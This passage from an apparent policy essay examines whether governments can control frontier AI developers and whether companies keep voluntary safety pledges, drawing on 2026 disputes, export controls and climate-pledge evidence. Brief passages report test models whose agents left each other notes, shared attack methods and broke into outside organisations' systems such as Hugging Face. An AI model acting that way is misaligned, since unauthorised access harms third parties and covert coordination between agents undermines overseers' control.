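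Even shareholders with real voting power might not use it to promote safety. They receive their full share of the profits from a risky release, while people who own no shares bear much of the possible harm. Bostrom answers that AGI could affect shareholders' lives so deeply that they would care about more than dividends. This is plausible for a catastrophe that would affect everyone, but less so for harm in a country where few people own shares, such as an attack that shuts down its hospitals.

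An online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* suggests making companies legally liable for the harm they cause to outsiders. That could help with harm that a court can measure and a company can afford to compensate. For larger harms, Bostrom's model relies on the host government to set safety rules, so a foreign shareholder that wanted to stop a training run would usually have to persuade the US government.

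Foreign shareholders would also have to trust the American promise not to seize or freeze their stakes. Bostrom expects powerful investors in many countries to defend the company's property rights because they would lose money if the promise were broken. But governments override property rights in serious conflicts. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. China would have to assume that its shares could be frozen too in a war over Taiwan.

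### What a leading developer would gain by joining

Congress created Comsat to join Intelsat, so the company had no choice about membership. The telephone company AT&T is a better comparison with a frontier AI developer. AT&T led much of the early research, launched its own communications satellite in 1962 and wanted to build its own international network. The US government preferred a system that would also serve poorer countries. AT&T needed government rockets, so it could not go ahead alone and instead became Comsat's largest shareholder.

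AI developers depend less on their government because they already have their own data centres and investors. Forethought's proposal therefore offers them training runs three to ten times larger than they could otherwise manage, along with help in getting chips and power. This might attract a company that was falling behind. The leader would have to share its methods with a project that might later give the contract to a competitor, so it would probably join only if members banned frontier training outside the project. That ban would be its main reason to join, and it would need an American law.

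Bostrom's model is easier for the leading company to accept because the company keeps its weights and its business. It could also gain subsidies and protection from nationalisation. In the version with a single company, governments might also hold back its competitors. The disadvantage for everyone else is that the company gives up very little control.

The American government also has to want to join. In the 1960s it chose a shared system without much foreign pressure, because it wanted to win goodwill in the Cold War and needed other countries to accept ground stations. Forethought lists similar benefits for AI, such as allied researchers, shared costs and a secure supply of chips. It also suggests that allies could threaten to stop selling chipmaking equipment. That threat is stronger than any the Europeans could make in 1964, but these allies rely on the United States for their defence.

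A government that joined could also change its mind, as the United States did with Intelsat. Forethought's split weights and kill switches are meant to make this harder. Splitting the weights protects stored copies, but a data centre needs the complete weights to run the model, and half the data centres would be in the United States. If the United States took over those data centres while the model was running, the other founders would have to use their kill switches before American engineers could disable the switches.

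## Can governments make frontier AI companies obey?

Licences, safeguards and joint projects all depend at some point on developers obeying government orders. A treaty among states may be enough if home states can command their companies. Otherwise, other governments will have to deal with the companies directly, or the home states will have to take them over.

Until 2026 there was little evidence on whether governments could make frontier AI companies obey, because they had rarely asked for anything the companies did not want to give. That year the US government made several demands of Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials could have punished a refusal of some of these under existing law. Others were requests that the company had its own reasons to grant, such as keeping a customer or avoiding a worse order. A government can safely promise other governments that a company will do something only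 if its law lets it require it, because a company that has agreed voluntarily may later refuse.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. A federal judge later set out the undisputed facts of the quarrel over these terms in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

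In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws without foreseeing what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

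Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to buy AI from other companies. Most of the government's other measures against Anthropic went beyond the law that Hegseth had first cited, which Congress passed in 2010 to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. That law does not let the secretary shut a company out of civilian agencies or forbid contractors to use its products for unrelated work. The Justice Department conceded in court that contractors could keep using Claude for such work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Hegseth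 never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them. They had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a danger. The day after he signed the designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

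On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might stop working during a military operation. Lin had found that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. Both could be right, because a model's training might still lead it to refuse a task. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

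The Pentagon hurt Anthropic but did not get what it had asked for. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but it kept both restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that the military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many, but it does not show that the government could have made Anthropic do the work. If Anthropic had been the only capable developer, the Pentagon would have had to find out whether it could force the company to comply.

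The dispute is also awkward for anyone who wants a treaty, because the government was demanding fewer restrictions. If states agreed to ban autonomous weapons, Anthropic's terms would already comply, and the Pentagon would have to change its policy.

### Mythos Preview and the June order

On 7 April 2026, while its lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced that it would keep its new model, Mythos Preview, from the public. The model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic would let organisations of its choice use it for cyber defence, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. Many AI treaties would give this kind of decision to governments, but no law required Anthropic to hold the model back or gave officials a say over who received it.

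Officials learned what Mythos could do largely because Anthropic briefed them. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei was discussing collaboration with senior White House staff, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using the model. By early May the White House was preparing guidance to help agencies get around the Pentagon's designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The government wanted Anthropic's newest product about two months after blacklisting the company. This supports the view that states depend on developers, at least to learn early what their models can do.

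The White House also began planning a pre-release review of new models. Axios describes a proposed working group of officials and technology executives to design it, and officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early ideas. The companies that would face the review were therefore helping to shape it.

According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. BGR describes the order he signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two texts nearly identical. If Lennett is right, the objections delayed the order by 12 days but changed little in the text.

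Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they select together with officials. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. The order's text makes access voluntary, although Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* describes it as a requirement.

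A developer that stays out therefore faces no penalty under the order. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that it could be at a disadvantage when bidding for government contracts or seeking early access to other companies' models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* predicts that the voluntary terms may appear in procurement rules. A company can weigh such incentives and decline, as Anthropic had just done with the Pentagon at considerable cost.

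### The Commerce Department takes two models offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a smaller group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Three days later the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

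Section 3(c) of Trump's order disclaimed any licensing power, but ten days later his government was demanding a licence. This was legally consistent because the order left each department's existing powers alone, and export control law allows the Commerce Department to tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. Developers who had taken comfort from section 3(c) were therefore still subject to export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the licence demand the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

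Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it disagreed with the directive but would comply. It had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and it said other companies' public models could find the same software flaws. It repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with a fair and open procedure. Since Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was sound.

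On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew all the controls. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fried adds that the company reportedly promised early access to its future frontier models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents these commitments as conditions for getting back online. If they were, Commerce used a legal power to obtain commitments that the June order had left voluntary.

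The clearest evidence in 2026 that a government can make a frontier developer obey came in June, when Anthropic took down its best products within hours. It had refused the Pentagon in February and sued in March. Defying the Pentagon had put its contracts at risk, whereas wilfully breaking export law can mean up to 20 years in prison.

This power is narrower than the shutdown made it seem. Export law restricts what foreigners may receive, so Anthropic could have kept selling Fable to Americans if it had been able to check its customers' nationalities. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate, so no court ruled on whether Lutnick had the authority he claimed.

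### From GPT-5.6 to the August framework

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, but Altman told employees that the company did not want this arrangement in the long term.

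The government had not imposed a licence on GPT-5.6, so OpenAI could have refused the request without breaking any order. But Altman had discussed the release with Lutnick, who had recently shut down Anthropic's models, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic probably made the request much harder to refuse. OpenAI may have been willing anyway, since it had been showing officials the model before the shutdown. Officials ran their tests, the White House cleared the launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July (Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

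In April Anthropic chose by itself which partners received its most advanced cyber models. CNBC reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for their lists of such partners, including the list for Project Glasswing. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government did not approve releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* concludes that Washington had gained control over distribution without a law or a regulator.

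On 4 August officials showed selected companies the unpublished testing framework that the June order had called for. Nolan learned some of its contents from people familiar with it. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either criterion. It appears to leave out open-weight models, although Chinese open-weight models are among those that worry Washington most. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review it.

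The framework gives the government no new legal power, but the policy analyst Adam Thierer told Nolan that it amounts to a "de facto licensing regime". Given what happened to Anthropic in June, that fairly describes what a large closed developer faces in practice. It fits open-weight developers poorly, because they may not be able to find out whether they can take part.

### Models that stay inside the company

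These interventions all concerned who could access a model, so they did little to control what a company does with its own models internally. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others. Nolan traces the incident to tests involving an unreleased model, whose agents had left each other notes and shared ways of attacking systems. A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

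Export controls do restrict some of a company's internal work. Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, which would be a serious problem for any laboratory with many researchers from abroad. The August framework reportedly also limits employees' access to a model during government review, but only if the company has handed the model over.

Export law would give the government only partial control over the example company. Sending the weights of its unreleased model from Texas to the Gulf is an export, so the Commerce Department could forbid the transfer by letter. It could also bar foreign staff at both sites from using the model. But it could not use export law to stop American employees in Texas from using the model to build its successor. For that, the United States would need a new statute, such as the stricter of the bills now before Congress.

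Officials also need to know that a worrying model exists. Under the June order, a developer approaches the government to ask whether its model is covered. The NSA's tests should help officials rely less on companies' judgement of what a model can do, but the NSA can test only the models it has.

### China's hold on its developers, and the EU's

Since 2023, China has required clearance for many public AI services. To get it, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can delay approval without having to justify the delay in an independent court.

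They have also punished technology companies that ignored their advice. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York although regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days the regulators stopped it from signing up new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later they fined it 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, writes in a report quoted by Fried that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Didi's case suggests that the boundaries still exist, since the company went against the regulators' advice, though its defiance was brief.

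The Chinese system has gaps similar to the American ones. The 2023 rules exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. Officials could still informally tell a developer to stop, and the developer would be unwise to refuse. But they could not recall an open-weight model once it is released, and so far they have let companies publish very capable ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. There is little evidence that Beijing wants to restrain its developers, although it almost certainly could.

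The European Union hosts none of the leading developers, so its power over them comes mainly from their wish to sell there. That wish can be enough to make a company change its product. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. Four weeks later OpenAI restored the service, with clearer privacy information and a check on users' ages.

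A developer can also keep its models out of a market rather than comply with the rules there. In 2024 Meta kept new models that could handle images as well as text out of the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The European Commission might hesitate to use its power to ban a dangerous model, because European businesses would lose a tool that competitors elsewhere could still use.

Europeans also learned in June that controlling access to their market does not give them the power to keep AI models available. When Anthropic switched off its models, a French government advisory council called it "the materialization of the kill switch", meaning Washington's ability to cut Europe off (Fried). No European authority could turn the models back on. A smaller country has even less bargaining power unless it acts with others.

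| What a government might want to do | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a public release | Export controls can block access for foreigners; no general licensing law | It can refuse clearance, but cannot recall open weights | It can ban the model from its own market |
| Restrict an unreleased model | It can control transfers abroad and use by foreign staff | The 2023 rules exempt it, but officials can give informal instructions | It has little hold on a model that nobody offers there |
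| Make a developer do certain work | It could try the Defense Production Act, which no court has tested for this | A 2017 law already requires companies to assist state intelligence work | It has no comparable power over a foreign developer |
| Face a challenge in court | Independent judges have ruled both for and against it | The party controls the courts | Independent judges can overturn its decisions |

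### From stopping a company to keeping a treaty

Suppose the United States had promised other countries that no American developer would release a dangerous model without testing it first. The methods used in summer 2026 would have been a poor way to keep that promise, even though they worked on Anthropic and OpenAI.

Other governments would first want to know what the rule was. Lutnick did not publicly name a standard that Fable 5 had failed, the NSA's tests are classified, and the August framework is unpublished. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained about "secret, voluntary rules". Some secrecy makes sense, because a published test for hacking ability could help attackers. But a government could publish who has to submit a model, when, and what happens if it fails, while keeping the test questions secret.

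They would also want the rule to outlast the people who made it. The next president could revoke the June 2026 order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and the controls on Fable and Mythos lasted only 18 days. A treaty partner would be wise to ask for a statute, because repealing one takes votes in both houses of Congress and companies would have time to build their procedures around it.

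Governments would also need to show other countries that a company had obeyed. Anyone could see that Anthropic had obeyed in June because its customers lost access. If the United States ordered a developer to stop training a model or to limit its use inside the company, nobody outside would notice any difference. China would have to rely on the word of the NSA, an intelligence agency that spies on it, and even American allies might want better evidence.

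A further difficulty is that the US government used its power for purposes different from a treaty's. Lutnick's letter kept foreigners from using American models, but a treaty would also have to protect them from harm by those models, and sometimes stop the American government from using a model as it liked. In the Pentagon dispute, officials punished a company for setting limits on the government's use of its models. Other states can reasonably conclude that Washington is able to restrain its developers without concluding that it would do so for their benefit.

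These are problems of law and political will, and Congress could fix much of the legal part by publishing a standard, giving a regulator power over internal models and letting foreign inspectors in. Companies that had outgrown the state's ability to punish them would be harder to deal with, but there is little sign of that in the 2026 record. Anthropic resisted a customer's demand and went to court, as companies in many industries do, and it complied when it faced the criminal law.

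For American developers, the evidence supports the case for a treaty among states more than the claim that governments have already lost control. It gives much less support to relying on the US government's current informal arrangements.

### An open refusal, a ruling or a relocation

No leading American developer has yet openly defied a binding order from its own government, so such a case would provide the most useful evidence. Suppose the Commerce Department forbade a company to share a new model with its foreign researchers and the company kept sharing it. Other governments could trust an American promise more if prosecutors charged the executives and the sharing stopped, but should trust it less if officials backed down because the military and the country's banks relied on the company's models.

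The rehearing that Anthropic wants in Washington would clarify how severely the government can treat a supplier that sets conditions, but not whether officials can block a release. A challenge to a letter like Lutnick's would be more informative on that question. Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the usual court review, so the company would probably have to argue that the letter went beyond the statute or violated its freedom of speech. The second argument has some precedent. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged export controls on encryption software as a restraint on speech. He won in the lower courts, but the government relaxed the rules before a final ruling. If judges gave model weights similar protection, the United States could struggle to carry out a treaty that restricted publishing weights.

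A developer might instead try to leave. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta at the end of that year. In January 2026 Chinese officials announced a review of whether the deal complied with their export rules, so the move had not put the company beyond Beijing's reach. A frontier developer would have far more to move. An American one would need its weights, its researchers and a steady supply of new chips in the new country. Washington could use export controls against the transfer of weights and chips, but not to stop researchers who chose to go. If a leading company left anyway and kept training frontier models against its home government's wishes, a treaty that relied on home states to control their companies would lose its main means of enforcement.

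## Do companies keep promises that no law enforces?

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its best models because ignoring the Commerce Department's letter could have been a crime. A government that relies on pledges cannot threaten prosecution, so it needs companies to keep their word even when that costs them money and their rivals may be breaking theirs. The longest record of such promises comes from climate policy, where thousands of companies have set public targets and some of the deadlines have passed.

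### Climate targets that ended in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. The companies had reported their targets to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from businesses. By 2021, 633 of them (61 per cent) had met their targets and 88 (8 per cent) had missed them. The other 320 (31 per cent) had stopped mentioning their targets.

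Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 arrived, Finnair's target for that year was missing from its financial statements. The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Some companies replaced their target with a tougher one, so a target that disappears is not always a broken promise. But Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for some of the vanished targets from the companies' own emissions figures, and 63 per cent of those would have failed. If the same share applied to all 320 vanished targets, about 28 per cent of the whole sample would have missed its target, rather than 8 per cent.

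The study found that missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price, environmental ratings or press coverage, or on the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders. The press reported only three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. But announcing the targets had improved companies' ratings and press coverage. A company could therefore benefit from making a promise and quietly drop it later with little consequence.

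Most companies kept their promises even though no law required them to. They did best in industries such as health care and finance, where cutting emissions is relatively cheap. In the energy industry, 39 per cent of the targets disappeared. AI companies may likewise keep a promise to publish a document more reliably than a promise to delay a product.

### The end of the banks' net-zero alliance

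A joint promise can also collapse when its most important members leave. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with the UN's support, and it grew to more than 140 members. They promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to publish targets along the way.

The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024 and January 2025, while Republican politicians were threatening such alliances with antitrust investigations. The big Canadian banks soon followed. In April 2025 the remaining members loosened their rules, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway, and the alliance closed in October.

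Most of the banks that left said they would keep their own targets, although Wells Fargo dropped its net-zero goals in February 2025. Among companies more broadly, Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that rollbacks were still the exception. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, though many of the targets are at risk.

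Political pressure pushed members to leave the alliance, even though their governments had once welcomed its pledge. AI developers could face similar pressure through antitrust law. If competitors agreed to delay their products for safety reasons, a hostile official could call the agreement collusion, unless Congress passed an exemption.

### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their pledges to the Biden administration: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect employees who might steal a model. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised.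 Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did best on watermarks and other ways to show that AI made a picture or recording, averaging 92 per cent. That average is high partly because half of the companies did not make models that produce pictures or recordings and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent.

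They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, and none got full marks. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but that is too high to fit the individual scores it describes.)

A zero does not prove that a company's security was poor. Companies have good reason to keep some defences secret, most of the commitments did not require them to publish evidence, and some signatories hardly develop models. But the study shows that an outsider could not tell whether most of the companies had kept this promise. For another government, that is nearly as bad as poor security, especially since the example company's model shut down hospitals because it was stolen.

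The scores also cannot show how much the pledges changed what companies did. Every company reported what its models can do, for instance, but companies advertise that to customers anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did differently because of each commitment.

### Missing frameworks and late safety reports

At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. Eight of the 20 had still not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

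The promise probably led companies to publish frameworks sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025. But publishing a framework doesn't necessarily commit a company to much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low scores. The wording was often so vague that nobody could tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

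Vague terms also caused disputes over safety reports, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. The company said that the early release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, and said that it did not need one because the model was not at the frontier.
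- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report in August. It had also missed its own deadline in May for a final safety framework.

Google and OpenAI could both argue that they had kept their promises, because no one outside the companies had the authority to define "release" or "frontier model", as a regulator could.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing a model's development or release if the model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

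Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. The federal government had done little about AI safety. A single company might also be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards, since RAND had found that security against the most capable states was not yet possible.

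Anthropic eased its safety restrictions mainly because of competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

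Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the company's existing protections and adds a public risk report every three to six months, which also covers internal models that pose significant extra risks. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over all its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe but has not yet matched them.

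The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. Anthropic's employees had told outsiders that the policy was binding, and some people had decided whether to support the company on that basis. But thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance rather than breaking the promise on the day of a release.

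Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, are more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They also think the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level. But they worry that other developers will copy the weaker promise without the risk reports. They argue that if the problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

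Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others continued, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the old promise. The episode does show how easily a company can change a pledge. Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, its board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up, and no one else has to agree. According to Anthropic's list of versions, the company revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

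Anthropic had retreated from its commitments before. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to protect model weights against, the same month it first applied that standard to a model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, criticised the company at the time.

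Yet in the same month it dropped the pause, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, at a cost it estimates at billions of dollars. thezvi sees more hope in a company that takes a stand now than in one that promises to do so later. That fits the evidence, but it is of little use to a treaty negotiator, who needs to know what the company will do later.

### Why a company may break a promise it would like to keep

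Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back a risky model or race to release it. The numbers in this table are invented, and a higher number is better for the company. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both companies do best if both hold back. If A expects B to hold back, A should too, because it gets 10 by holding back and 8 by racing. If A expects B to race, A should also race, because it gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so two companies that would both rather be careful may end up racing because neither trusts the other.

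Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back gives A an average of 10*p*, and racing gives it 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. A pledge from B helps if it raises *p* above two thirds, and a record of broken pledges lowers *p*.

A penalty makes trust less important. If a government fines any company that races 2 points, A needs to be only one-third confident that B will hold back. If the fine is 5 points, A should hold back regardless, since racing would give it 3 instead of 10 if B holds back, and −1 instead of 0 if B races.

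A clause that releases each company from its promise if the other races can help even without a fine. Suppose B breaks its promise, and A notices and starts racing too. A is late, so it gets 3, which is better than 0. B has only a short head start, so it gets 5 instead of 8. A now needs to be only one-sixth confident that B will hold back.

| Rule | How confident A must be that B will hold back |
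|---|---|
| Promise only | More than 67 per cent |
| Fine of 2 points | More than 33 per cent |
| Release clause | More than 17 per cent |
| Fine of 5 points | A holds back in any case |

The release clause works only if each company can see what the other is doing. A developer can hide a training run from its rivals for months, and a false rumour could set off a race that neither company wanted. Once one company has cheated, the clause no longer protects the public because both companies then race, whereas a fine could still deter them.

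Anthropic's old policy was close to this arrangement. It committed the company to hold back, with an escape clause if a rival went ahead. Under the new policy, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Two evenly matched companies would both hold back under the old policy, but under the new one each could wait for the other to strengthen its safeguards first.

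The example assumes that neither company wants to race if the other holds back, which is a generous assumption. If racing alone were worth 12 points instead of 8, each company would race even if it fully trusted the other. The 5-point fine would still stop both.

To deter a company from racing, fines have to be large compared with what it would gain. California's fines are too small, but the EU's maximum is 3 per cent of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, that is €900 million, which might well change its decision.

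### Promises that became law

Supporters of pledges can cite steps that AI companies have taken since 2023 that no law required at the time. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. It also says that its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put those filters into use in May 2025.

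Companies have also disclosed embarrassing incidents. By the end of September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino). Pledges may not be the only reason for these disclosures, because the victims of a break-in may go public themselves, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to report serious incidents to the state.

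The strongest evidence in favor of pledges is that legislators copied them. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including state bills, the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. California and New York passed such laws in 2025, and New York's requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has since made outside evaluation compulsory, which goes further than the companies' promises at Seoul.

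Legislators found these laws easier to write because companies had already tried frameworks of their own. The companies had shown that the work was feasible, so they could hardly call it impossible. But the laws in California and New York left out some of the more costly ideas. Earlier versions of both bills required outside evaluation, but the final laws did not. The governor of California vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely.

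Turning a pledge into law can also make companies promise less. California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so every ambitious commitment in it becomes a legal risk. Anthropic now has a compliance framework for its legal duties that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. That is sensible legal practice, but the law may then enforce only the more cautious document. A legislature can avoid this by setting a minimum standard itself.

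### Evidence still to come

It is too early to say whether the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 will keep it. All six will probably hire an external auditor by the 31 December deadline, because an auditor costs little and missing the date would be embarrassing. It will be harder to find out what happens when an auditor objects to a model the company is about to sell, because the auditor reports to the company's board.

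Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now faces a class action over the break-in. If the claimants win substantial damages, developers will have a financial reason to keep their safety promises even if Congress passes no law.

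A long and expensive pause would be the most informative event. If a developer found that its new model had crossed the company's own risk threshold, and held the model back for six months while a competitor released a similar one, sceptics would have to reconsider. thezvi has promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic does something like this. If the developer raised its threshold instead, governments would know not to rely on such promises. OpenAI exercised restraint when it halted a rollout in September 2026, but that does not show what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

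Researchers could also learn more from companies' ordinary conduct by repeating the study by Wang and colleagues with outside testers who try to steal model weights. The tests would distinguish companies that keep their security measures secret from those that neglect security. Researchers could then compare how well the same companies keep the promises that California now enforces and those that remain voluntary. If the difference were small, governments could safely leave more to pledges while they negotiate a treaty.

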